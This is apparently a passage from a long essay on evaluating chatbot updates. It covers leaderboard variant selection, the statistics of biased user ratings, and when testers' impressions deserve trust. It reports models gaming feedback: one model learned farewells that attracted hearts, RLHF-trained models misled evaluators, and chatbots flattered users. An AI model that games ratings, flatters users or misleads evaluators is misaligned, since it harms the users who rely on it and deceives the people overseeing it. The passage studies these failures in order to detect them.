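Picking the best of many scores raises the result even when the models are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. The researchers secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points, so luck can explain the 17-point gap. If a company entered 27 equally good variants with that margin of error, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high.

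When variants of a model really differ, voters prefer some to others. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well on internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and luck is a less convincing explanation for a gap of that size. A company that publishes only the higher score is using the votes to find the version that suits voters' taste, as well as exploiting chance. People want a leaderboard to identify that version if voters' taste is sound, but otherwise this selection can spread a fault.

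Training on data from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard can make a model much better at the kind of prompt its visitors type without improving it much in general. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different shares of leaderboard data. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the leaderboard's rankings. The improvement on other tasks was limited.

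Users of the final product may not get the version that did well on the leaderboard. The organisers did not guarantee that the two versions were the same, and the Llama 4 case drew attention to this.

Many of these researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they say they began the study because they were frustrated with how the leaderboard's organisers had treated one of those models. Their motives don't affect the experiment with identical copies, which anybody could repeat, but they matter more for the charge of favouritism. The researchers complained to the organisers in November 2024 that some models appeared in far fewer contests than others, and the next month the organisers published a policy promising consistent treatment. In early 2025 the researchers still found that the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 per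 cent of a day's contests, while the figure for Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3 per cent.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that Chatbot Arena's organisers permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and set a public limit on how many variants a company can test at once, such as three. These rules would remove most of the advantage companies gain from picking lucky scores, but they wouldn't stop voters from preferring wrong answers.

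### When people can tell what helped them

The gap between what people like and what benefits them also occurs in teaching. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) measured it among university physics students in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*. They randomly assigned students to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to active classes, where students worked on problems themselves. Both groups covered the same content and received the same handouts, and the instructor didn't try to persuade anyone that one method was better. The students in active classes learned more but felt they had learned less.

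Interviews suggest why. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, students found the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. A polished lecture is easy to follow, and Deslauriers told the magazine that students mistake this ease for learning, though they will have forgotten the material an hour later. Students in the active classes still felt positive about how much they had learned. A university that relied only on student satisfaction would have seen no problem with either method, and if it had compared the two, it would have kept the lectures.

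Deslauriers and colleagues could expose the mistake because physics tests have right answers. No such test exists for questions like whether a man should apologise to his sister, so researchers have to use substitutes such as a forum's verdict. A critic can always reply that the user knew the family better than the forum did.

The students' mistake also didn't have to be permanent. *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method*, a University of Nebraska–Lincoln summary of the same research, notes that students can discover the value of active classes for themselves over a semester. By then they have more to judge by than how a class felt. The regretful Claude users had also seen the results of the chatbot's advice before the conversation ended, and they rated it lower.

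Both cases suggest that ratings follow quality more closely when people can see the result before rating. Much everyday chatbot use is like this. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within a minute whether it works, so a thumbs-up after that is decent evidence that it did. Sharma and colleagues assume something similar when they suggest that complaints about basic failures may have become rarer in Claude's ratings as the models improved. But none of these studies compared ratings of code or formulas with whether they worked, so the claim is based more on common sense than on measurement.

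Some users can also recognise flattery without first getting a bad result. *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of comments on YouTube videos about AI and therapy, describes regular users who make the chatbot argue both sides or challenge its compliments. One asks, "Or are you just massaging my ego?" In the study of the stress chatbot, a participant who had received plenty of validation thought being challenged might have been better. If most users were like this, flattery would lower ratings. Neither study measured how common such users are, and people who comment on videos about AI therapy have probably thought about the subject more than most.

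These experiments show that people can prefer what harms them, but not how often they do. Cheng and colleagues picked imagined disputes in which GPT-4o had contradicted the forum, because they needed a flattering answer and a critical one to compare. Sharma and colleagues chose prompts that tended to produce bad answers. These choices make sense for testing whether an effect exists, but estimating its frequency would require a random sample of ordinary conversations, the users' ratings, and some measure of how things turned out for the users weeks later.

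A developer could correct some misleading ratings by asking users to rate the response again two weeks later. The man who stopped his antidepressant might well take back his thumbs-up. The delay would help much less with the user who has accepted a conspiracy theory, since two weeks of believing it may make him more certain. His second rating would then be as favourable as his first, and the developer would need someone who already knew the theory was false to judge the response.

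## Why more ratings do not remove a shared error

Asking more users removes only part of the error in a chatbot's ratings. Some people rate too generously, as a user who has accepted a conspiracy theory will, and others too harshly, so some of their mistakes cancel out. The error they share remains, even if a company collects ratings from millions of users.

### What averaging can and cannot do

Suppose an answer deserves the score *t*. Users' ratings miss *t* for two reasons. There is a shared error *b*, which pushes everyone the same way, for instance because the answer flatters them all. There is also an individual error *e*, which depends on a person's mood, habits and misreadings. User *i* therefore gives the rating

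*t* + *b* + *eᵢ*.

Assume that the individual errors are independent, average out to zero across all users, and have a standard deviation of σ. The average of *n* ratings then misses *t* by *b* + *ē*, where *ē* is the average of the *n* individual errors. Squaring this gives *b*² + 2*bē* + *ē*². The middle term is zero on average, because *ē* is. The last term is σ²/*n* on average, because the variances of independent errors add up to *n*σ² and dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*². So

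mean squared error = *b*² + σ²/*n*.

The square root of this is the typical error of the average. Extra ratings shrink σ²/*n* but leave *b*² as it was.

The table uses invented numbers on a five-point scale. The users share a large error, and the testers share a small one.

| Raters | Shared error *b* | Individual spread σ | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
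| 10,000 users | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 users | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 tester | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 5 testers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

Five testers are more accurate than a million users here, although a single tester is less accurate than a hundred users. This result depends on *b*, the users' shared error. If *b* fell below 0.37, 10,000 users would be more accurate than the five testers, and if it fell to 0.05 they would be much more accurate.

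An A/B test removes some shared error because it compares two versions. If users overrate every chatbot by half a point, the half-point cancels out when one version's rating is subtracted from the other's. The harmful part of *b* is the amount by which users overrate the new version relative to the old one, including any overrating caused by flattery found only in the new version.

### Turning "outweigh" into a number

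The same arithmetic can supply the weight that the release formula at the start left open. Let *T* be the testers' mean squared error (0.138 in the example) and *U* the users' (0.250). If the company gives testers the weight *w* and the two groups' errors are independent, the combined verdict has a mean squared error of

*w*²*T* + (1 − *w*)²*U*.

This is smallest when *w* = *U*/(*T* + *U*), which makes the weights inversely proportional to the squared errors. Testers get about 64 per cent of the weight and users 36 per cent, and each tester counts about 3,600 times as much as each user. The typical error falls to 0.30, lower than for either group alone, so even the less accurate group is worth including.

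These weights assume that the company doesn't know which way each group errs. If it knew that users overrated this update by exactly 0.5, it could subtract 0.5 and rely on them almost completely, with a typical error of 0.015. With flattery, a company can guess the direction of the error but rarely its size, which it would have to measure, for example by planting a known fault in a trial.

Testers can share an error too, such as marking down any version that feels unfamiliar. If that habit raised the testers' *b* to 0.4, the typical error of the five testers would be 0.54, slightly worse than the users', and adding more testers with the same habit could not bring it below 0.40. How much averaging over experts helps therefore depends on why they agree. The two groups may also make the same mistake, such as preferring confident prose. If the testers' original error of 0.1 always ran in the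 same direction as the users' 0.5, the best combination would have a typical error of 0.33 instead of 0.30, and the users' share of the weight would drop to about 30 per cent. Agreement between the groups would also be weaker evidence than it appeared.

### The best case for the crowd

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for trusting large groups in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version of his theorem. It assumes that a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It also assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that whether one member is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches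 certainty.

A majority vote becomes more accurate quickly as the group grows. If each user has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better version, a majority of 101 users is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. For a majority of five independent testers to match the larger group, each tester would have to be right about 96 per cent of the time. So when the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem hold, a company should follow its users and ignore the doubts of a handful of staff.

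Users' votes in a trial are not necessarily independent, even though the users never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who don't influence one another can still be right or wrong together, because they share evidence, concepts or circumstances. Users in a trial all judge answers from the same models, so a model that flatters everyone gives them all the same reason to make the same mistake.

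Considering flattering updates separately makes the theorem's independence condition plausible again, because among those updates one user's mistake may tell us nothing more about the next user's. But the theorem also requires each user to be right more often than wrong, which may not be true for flattering updates. If each user has a 45 per cent chance of being right, adding users makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and a majority of 1,001 users would pick the better version less than once in a thousand trials.

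Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who call voter independence "notoriously violated", prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In an invented example of this, four updates in five are straightforward, and each user has a 55 per cent chance of judging them correctly. The fifth is misleading, and the chance drops to 45 per cent. A single user is right 53 per cent of the time overall. A crowd of 1,001 is right about 80 per cent of the time, and a crowd of a million does no better, because it still fails on the misleading updates.

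Suppose the company also has a panel of testers that is right 70 per cent of the time on both sorts of update. The company would make worse decisions by always following the panel than by always following its users. But if it could recognise the misleading updates and follow the panel only on those, it would be right about 94 per cent of the time. This favours giving testers priority on particular questions rather than the deciding vote in every conflict, provided the company can tell which questions mislead users.

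### Who presses the button

Ratings can also share an error because of who gives them. Meta's users rarely gave hearts, and professionals at work do not rate much more often. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers pressed a thumbs button on 0.6 per cent of roughly 36,000 turns, and in 2 per cent of conversations.

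Users who give no feedback may differ from those who do. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25 per cent of users' messages, and notes that satisfied users often simply end the conversation. Other users may leave a rating only when they are delighted, and either habit distorts the average.

A small difference in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click can distort an approval rate, even with a million ratings. In an invented example, a chatbot sends a billion messages and users are satisfied with 80 per cent of them. They press thumbs-up on 1.1 of every thousand satisfactory messages and thumbs-down on 0.7 of every thousand unsatisfactory ones. The company receives 880,000 thumbs-up and 140,000 thumbs-down, so its approval rate is 86.3 per cent. That is more than six points too high, although the usual margin of error for a million ratings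 is less than a tenth of a point. A survey of about 40 randomly chosen users would have been about as accurate, provided they all answered.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact identity for such errors. If *n* members of a population of *N* answer, the average of their answers misses the population average by

ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *s*.

Here *s* is the spread of opinion in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether they answer. With random sampling, ρ is close to zero and gets closer as the population grows. When people select themselves, nothing keeps it small enough. The size of the random sample that would do equally well is approximately

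*n*/(*N* − *n*) ÷ ρ²,

so what matters is the share of the population that answers, and a million ratings may be a tiny share.

In the thumbs example, ρ is only about 0.005. Meng estimated a correlation of the same size, but negative, for how willingly Donald Trump's supporters reported their preference in a large survey before the 2016 US election. He calculated that with a correlation that size, answers from 2.3 million voters, 1 per cent of those eligible, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. A researcher who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would be badly overconfident, since the true value would lie about 76 standard errors from the estimate. The researcher would also need an outside benchmark to estimate ρ, because the data include only people who answered.

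*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of how many American adults had received a first dose of a Covid vaccine. One survey recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook. In April 2021 its estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people, and by May it was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with 75,000 answers per round was 14 points too high. The third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 people per round but was off by 4 points, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

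The official counts also had errors, but Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of up to 10 per cent. They could explain only part of the gap. The Facebook survey had too few people without a degree, who were less likely to have had the vaccine. The Census Bureau adjusted its results for education and race and still missed by more than ten points. Pooling many surveys may not help either, because averaging surveys, like averaging people, does not remove errors that mostly run in one direction. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German vaccination surveys with a benchmark and found 24 significantly too high and only five significantly too low.

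A shared error can distort trends too, so it matters even to a company that only wants to know whether its ratings have improved. The two large American surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Sharma and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with Claude. Among conversations that users had rated, those with disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. They could not tell how much of the increase came from the new models, from users confiding more, or from a change in who left ratings.

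A/B tests are safer because they compare both versions over the same weeks. They randomise which version each user gets, but users still decide whether to rate it. If the new version's warmth makes satisfied users more likely to press thumbs-up, its score rises even though no more users are satisfied.

For a company that wants to know what its users think, the better remedy is to choose users at random and work hard to get answers from them. The vaccine surveys do not show that experts should replace users. Axios and Ipsos did well because they recruited ordinary people carefully, by post, and lent tablets to those without internet access, whereas five testers are not a sample of the user population. Small size was no advantage in itself, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure. *Exploring the big data paradox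 for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that a survey of 25,000 people in India was only as accurate as a random sample of two, and a designed survey of 2,700 only as accurate as a random sample of nine.

Even a perfect sample would still contain the users' errors of judgement. Meng's identity applies only when the recorded answers can be trusted. An adult knows whether they have had a vaccine, but the man who stopped his antidepressant didn't know whether the advice was good. Nam and colleagues tried to gather more feedback by using a language model to detect approval or frustration in what developers typed next. This produced a signal on about 8 per cent of turns, over 13 times as many as the buttons did. But as they point out, a developer can be satisfied with an answer that is plausible and subtly wrong, and reading more users' reactions doesn't correct that error.

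### Rare harm inside a rising average

An average can also mislead when everyone answers and nobody misjudges anything. Suppose 999 users in 1,000 rate an update 0.05 points higher than the old version, on average, because it is a little pleasanter. The remaining user follows its advice, comes to serious harm, and rates it 4 points lower. The mean changes by

(999 × 0.05 − 4)/1,000 ≈ +0.046.

The ratings in this trial share no error, and a larger trial would only make the company more certain that ratings had gone up. The harmed user would have to lower their rating by about 50 points to cancel the other users' small gains, but a scale from one to five allows a drop of at most four. A user who ends up in hospital therefore can't lower the average any further than one who strongly disliked the jokes.

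Rare faults still affect many people when a service is large. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and calculate that at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. An overall average can hide these faults because they are more common in some subjects than in others. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent in software development, which made up some 40 per cent of use. With separate averages for each subject, high ratings from programmers would no longer mask problems in conversations about relationships, but the averages would still not reveal harm that users enjoyed.

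Testers who chat with a model in the ordinary way will often miss rare faults too. If a fault appears at random in one conversation in a thousand, a tester who holds 200 conversations has an 18 per cent chance of meeting it, and five such testers together have a 63 per cent chance. They can improve the odds by seeking out risky situations, but they have to think of the right ones. At least one of a million users will almost certainly encounter the fault. The company can learn of it by examining individual cases and reports, which an average discards.

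### Training and testing on the same signal

The examples so far treated *b* as fixed, but training on users' ratings can make it grow. Suppose one change to a model improves its answers by 0.1 points, and users rate the improvement accurately. A second change makes the answers 0.1 points worse but adds flattery, which users overrate by 0.3. The second change raises ratings by 0.2 points and the first by only 0.1, so training favours the second, and so does a trial that uses the same kind of ratings. Recruiting new users for the trial doesn't help if they overrate flattery as much as the users whose ratings trained the model.

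In Meta's experiment with hearts, for example, the model's scores for helpfulness and safety fell as Han and colleagues gave hearts more weight in training. When hearts had too much weight, the model began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without improving the answer. The model that predicted hearts also tended to give low scores to proper refusals of harmful requests, because users rarely reward a refusal. A trial that measured only hearts would not have counted any of this against the new version. The researchers noticed the problems because they also read the answers and kept separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

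The heart-predicting model had looked very reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the hearts users actually gave. But Meta had not trained those versions directly on hearts. A signal can track quality reasonably well when nobody is optimising for it, then stop tracking it once a model learns ways to raise the signal that are easier than improving quality.

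*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured the same effect on tasks with correct answers. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training described earlier. It raised human approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points in question answering, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely improved. The share of answers that evaluators misjudged also rose, from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent in programming and from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent in one of the question-answering set-ups, which is worse than chance. When evaluators are wrong more often than right, Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority vote among more of them would usually be less accurate than one of them alone.

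The wrong answers of models trained on a more accurate reward misled the evaluators far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original reward caused the problem. An independent check therefore has to use something that the training did not reward, such as running the program or looking up the court case. A tester's judgement can also be an independent check, but only if the tester is not misled in the same ways as the users.

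## When a tester's impression deserves trust

A tester can correct users' ratings only by noticing something that users overlook or enjoy. Often the tester has a feeling but no reasons for it, as apparently happened before the April 2025 update. Such feelings range from remarkably accurate to worthless among professionals, depending largely on what they have had the chance to learn.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

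The psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his career studying fire commanders and other people who decide well by feel, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his showing how intuition goes wrong. When they compared their views in a 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they found that they mostly agreed. The article treats skilled intuition as a form of recognition. A cue in the situation calls up a pattern from memory, and the person may never know what the cue was. For this to work, the environment must contain cues that reliably go with the thing being judged, and the person must have learned them through long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

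An intensive-care nurse who senses that a newborn is falling ill meets both conditions. Early infection affects how a baby looks and behaves, and she sees many babies and soon finds out which ones were infected. A trader with a hunch about a share price fails the first condition, because the current price would already reflect any public information that predicted a change. The cues don't have to be certain, since poker players learn to make better bets even though they lose many good ones.

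A tester judging tone or evasiveness is in a similar position to the nurse. If a chatbot flatters, lectures or dodges the question, the signs are in the reply, and a tester can read hundreds of replies in a week. The tester can also check a judgement quickly, though less conclusively than with a blood test, by comparing the reply with the company's written standard, asking a colleague, or putting the same question to the old version of the chatbot.

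Testers have a much harder time learning to judge whether a new version will harm people, because the harm may come months later, to somebody they never hear about. They also get little practice. OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. If one in ten had a serious fault, as in the earlier made-up case, a tester there would meet a faulty update about once every two years, which is far too rarely to learn to recognise one. The same tester may therefore deserve a good deal of trust when judging that a reply is flattering, but very little when predicting that a release will hurt people. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals. Auditors, for example, can be skilled with hard figures and much weaker at sensing fraud.

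People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease he had predicted. Testers face a milder form of this problem. If a company releases a version despite their unease and then shows them excellent user ratings, they learn to distrust a feeling that may have been right. If the company listens to them and cancels the release, they learn nothing, because nobody finds out what the version would have done.

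The two conditions apply to domain experts too. A psychiatrist reading the chatbot's advice to quit an antidepressant after a week has probably seen patients stop too fast and seen the effects soon afterwards. But she may never learn whether this particular man relapses next year. A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein cite, listed psychiatrists and clinical psychologists among the professions whose experienced members judged poorly. Nurses and physicians did well on some tasks and badly on others. For predictions about individual patients, simple statistical rules usually do at least as well as clinicians. This is no reason to doubt what the psychiatrist knows about reducing a dose safely, which she can check against published guidance.

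### Evidence that practice sharpens perception

There is no good public measurement of how well testers spot a chatbot's faults, but researchers have measured a related skill, telling AI-written text from human writing. The signs are mostly stylistic, some people practise daily, and the right answer is known. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), readers judged whether each of 60 articles was written by a human or by AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half, each from the title and subtitle of one of the real articles.

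Russell and colleagues began with five readers. Four never used language models, or never used them for writing. They caught 57 per cent of the AI articles but mistook about half of the human ones for AI, so they were more or less guessing. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and got nearly everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did about as well. On average, the five experienced readers caught 93 per cent of the AI articles and misjudged about 3 per cent of the human ones.

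The first experienced reader proves little, because the researchers noticed that person's background only after seeing the score. The four recruits are better evidence, because the researchers chose them for their background. Still, even if slightly under half of such people had the skill, all four recruits would succeed about one time in twenty.

The readers got no feedback during the study on whether their answers were right. They had presumably already had such feedback at work, since a person who edits ChatGPT's drafts all day knows where the drafts came from. They had met both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions without any formal training.

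The five experienced readers then judged four harder sets of 60 articles, half of them again AI-written. The table gives the percentage of AI articles each reader caught. In the last column, the model was told to disguise its writing.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| Reader 2 | 97 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 87 |
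| Reader 3 | 87 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 0 |
| Reader 4 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reader 5 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Majority of the five | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

The readers' majority vote misjudged one article in 300 and never mistook a human article for an AI one. Individual readers were less reliable. Reader 2 mistook 30 per cent of the human articles in the Claude set for AI ones, and Reader 1 mistook 23 per cent in the last set.

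The panel did well because its members looked for different things. Reader 1 noticed the names in the articles (well over half of the GPT-4o and Claude articles included an Emily or a Sarah). Reader 4 paid attention to how an article flowed, and Reader 5 to whether the quotations sounded like speech. Their mistakes therefore tended to fall on different articles. In the disguised set, where Reader 3 caught nothing, a majority vote would still catch about 97 per cent of the AI articles if the other four readers erred independently. The actual vote caught all 30. A company choosing five testers should look for people who notice different things, because testers who learned the same cues will make the same errors.

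A randomised experiment suggests that people get better at recognising AI writing when they learn straight away whether each judgement was right. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Half the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right, and the rest learned their results only at the end. The group with immediate feedback became significantly more accurate, although each person saw only 17 scored pairs and received no advice about what to look for. Participants had started with wrong ideas about AI writing, for example about how rigid its style would be.

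A developer could train testers in the same way by planting a known fault in one of two versions, asking them to pick the faulty one, and telling them the answer immediately. A few dozen rounds would give them more clear feedback than years of real releases, and produce a record of how often each tester was right.

Without practice, people mostly fail to tell AI writing from human writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably do so with news, even when the AI was a small open model. Their accuracy fell further after about 30 items, and they increasingly answered "fake". If testers tire in the same way, what they flag late in a long session deserves less weight than what they flag in the first hour.

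A tester's confidence is a poor substitute for a record of accurate judgements, and a company that listens most to its most confident tester may be rewarding temperament. Russell's inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 even though they were guessing, while experienced readers rated theirs at 4.4. Without feedback, Milička's participants made the most errors when they felt surest. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly useless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

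### When a new model changes the cues

Reader 3 is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on experienced testers. This reader caught between 87 and 100 per cent of the AI articles in the first three sets, but only 17 per cent of those by o1-pro, a newer kind of model that none of the readers had encountered. Reader 3 had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both freely. Reader 2 had trouble with Claude for a similar reason. That reader relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, had never used Claude, and didn't know which words it overuses.

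*When Detection Fails* (2025) reports the same problem among people without special experience. They identified tweets correctly 61 per cent of the time when the AI tweets came from an ordinary model, and 54 per cent after researchers trained the model further on tweets. Participants expected AI tweets to have formal language, correct grammar and too many hashtags, which helped them before the extra training and misled them after it.

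The style of flattery can also change from one model to the next. A tester who learned to recognise it in 2025 may associate it with exclamation marks and compliments. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people favoured a chatbot that took their side whether its tone was warm or flat. If a later model dropped the compliments but still agreed with everything, an experienced tester might mistakenly report an improvement.

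Testers may still notice that something has changed. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise, though they have much less confidence in people's ability to tell their own sound intuitions from faulty ones. So when a seasoned tester says that a version feels strange, it probably is different in some way, and the difference is worth investigating. The impression doesn't show that the difference is harmful, and on a new kind of model the tester's experience may be of little help in judging whether it is.

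Some of this perceptual work no longer needs people. In Russell's study, GPT-4o and o1 were poor at detecting AI text when simply asked to, and missed most of the disguised articles. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes all three researchers from the earlier study, repeated the exercise with newer models on some 36,000 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of fully AI-written texts and misjudged one of 9,687 human ones. The commercial detector Pangram caught the same share. The new study tested no human readers, so its results can be compared with people only indirectly, through an earlier version of Pangram that matched the five readers' majority in 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate, cost $27 per thousand documents. A panel of five readers would cost $10,000 for the same number, at the $2 per article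 that Russell and colleagues paid each reader.

If models can learn to recognise AI prose this well, they can probably learn to recognise many faults of tone, but somebody has to ask them to. Desai's models had instructions to judge authorship, whereas in April 2025 no release test checked whether the model was flattering people. A tester who notices a fault nobody was looking for shows the company what to measure, and after that a model may well measure it more cheaply.

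### Judgement that testers cannot explain

The nurses who could spot infections before blood tests did were at first unable to say how, but this was no evidence against their judgement. When researchers took them through specific incidents, the nurses described a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

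Russell and colleagues found something similar while preparing the disguised articles. They paid each experienced reader $45 for a list of the signs they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that avoided everything in it. Four of the five readers still caught at least 87 per cent of these articles. The readers may have been using signs they hadn't listed, or o1-pro may have followed the guidebook badly, since some familiar signs remained.

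The researchers also gave GPT-4o the guidebook as instructions for detecting AI text. Its overall detection rate rose from 71 to 76 per cent, and its false alarms rose from 7 to 9 per cent. The readers' written rules evidently conveyed only a small part of their skill, at least to that model.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether stated criteria capture expert judgement. Nine professionals from language-technology research and the IT industry had scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores through model editing, which makes targeted changes to a trained model based on a few examples. In one condition the model also received the expert's professional background, and in another it also received the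 criteria the expert claimed to use.

Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one and improved it for one. Accuracy started between 20 and 39 per cent and typically fell by about three percentage points, though for one expert it fell by 13. Adding the experts' reasoning about sample proposals to the criteria also left accuracy below its starting level for seven of the nine.

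Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. That may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Researchers mostly use model editing to change facts, and it may be a poor way to teach a standard of judgement. The model was small, and a larger one might have made better use of the criteria. The experts described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. The result could also be due to chance, since a split at least as uneven as seven to one, in either direction, would occur about 7 per cent of the time if criteria made no difference.

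Some experts may also have had no stable standard to describe. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5 per cent of the scores were the same, although none had moved by more than one point. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of scores, and the percentages would fit as few as eight. Business forecasting meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions poorly, because experts who call a proposal innovative may wait years to find out from the market whether they were right. Consistent with this, the edited model matched experts' scores for technical validity 36 per cent of the time and for innovativeness only 4 per cent. Flattery should be closer to technical validity in this respect, because it is visible in the text.

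When a tester gives a firm verdict but can't explain it, a company has to look at how often that tester has been right about similar faults. The lack of an explanation doesn't show whether the verdict rests on deep unspoken knowledge, because experts without such knowledge can also be firm and unable to give their reasons.

Before any editing, Lin and colleagues also tried showing the model a few proposals with the expert's scores. This raised accuracy for all nine experts, by 4 to 21 percentage points, compared with giving the model no examples. Examples seem to convey a judgement better than a description does, so a tester who can't explain what is wrong with a version can still help by sharing the conversations where it went wrong.

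### Turning a vibe into a repeatable test

Itzhak and colleagues, whose survey found that informal testing is common, also tried to make it repeatable. They studied 40 public comparisons of AI models from blogs, forums and videos. Reviewers chose what to ask, including how hard the task was and how much they left unsaid. They also chose what to look for in the answer, such as clarity, tone or how well it fitted their work. Itzhak and colleagues define vibe-testing as evaluation in which people tailor both choices to themselves. So if a tester writes down both choices, other people can repeat the test.

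They built an automated version for programming tasks. A language model turns a short description of a user, such as a beginner learning Python, into a profile of what that person would ask and value. The system then rewrites standard test questions to suit that person. Two models answer each question, and a panel of AI judges compares the answers on the qualities in the profile. The judges see each pair in both orders, because AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first. If only one answer works as a program, it wins regardless of style.

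The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. On the standard questions, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller open model in 3 per cent of comparisons made on the beginner's behalf. On questions rewritten in the beginner's manner, it won 77 per cent. It won only 6 per cent after neutral rewording, so a change of wording alone does not explain the increase. For an advanced developer, the rewriting lowered GPT-5.1's share from 91 to 58 per cent.

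These figures come from invented users and three AI judges, two of which were the models being compared. Six graduate students compared some of the answers and usually agreed with the judges on the original questions. The check on the rewritten questions was too small and difficult to be conclusive, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Even so, two testers who disagree about a version may both be describing it accurately because they asked it different things, and nobody can tell whether that is the case without seeing their prompts.

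A developer could adapt the procedure by replacing the user's taste with its own written standard. If a tester says a new version is too agreeable, a colleague could write down the kind of prompt that led to this impression (say, a risky plan described with enthusiasm) and the quality to judge (whether the reply mentions the risk). The developer could then run hundreds of such prompts through the old and new versions.

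### What a checkable remark contains

A colleague can't test "It feels slightly off", but could test a report like this: "I said I was leaving my job tomorrow to sell candles and had no savings. It called the plan brave and offered to draft my resignation letter. The current version asked how long my money would last. I think the new one backs any plan that the user sounds excited about." This report includes the prompt, the reply, a comparison with another version and a guess at the fault. Itzhak and colleagues required almost as much of the public reviews they collected, which had to name the models, describe at least one concrete test and give a judgement.

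The tester should record the whole conversation and any settings, because a fault may appear only after several turns or when the chatbot's memory is on. The tester should also copy the reply exactly, since the chatbot may answer differently next time. Comparing the reply with an earlier version's shows whether the fault is new, and a guess at the cause helps the tester choose other prompts to try.

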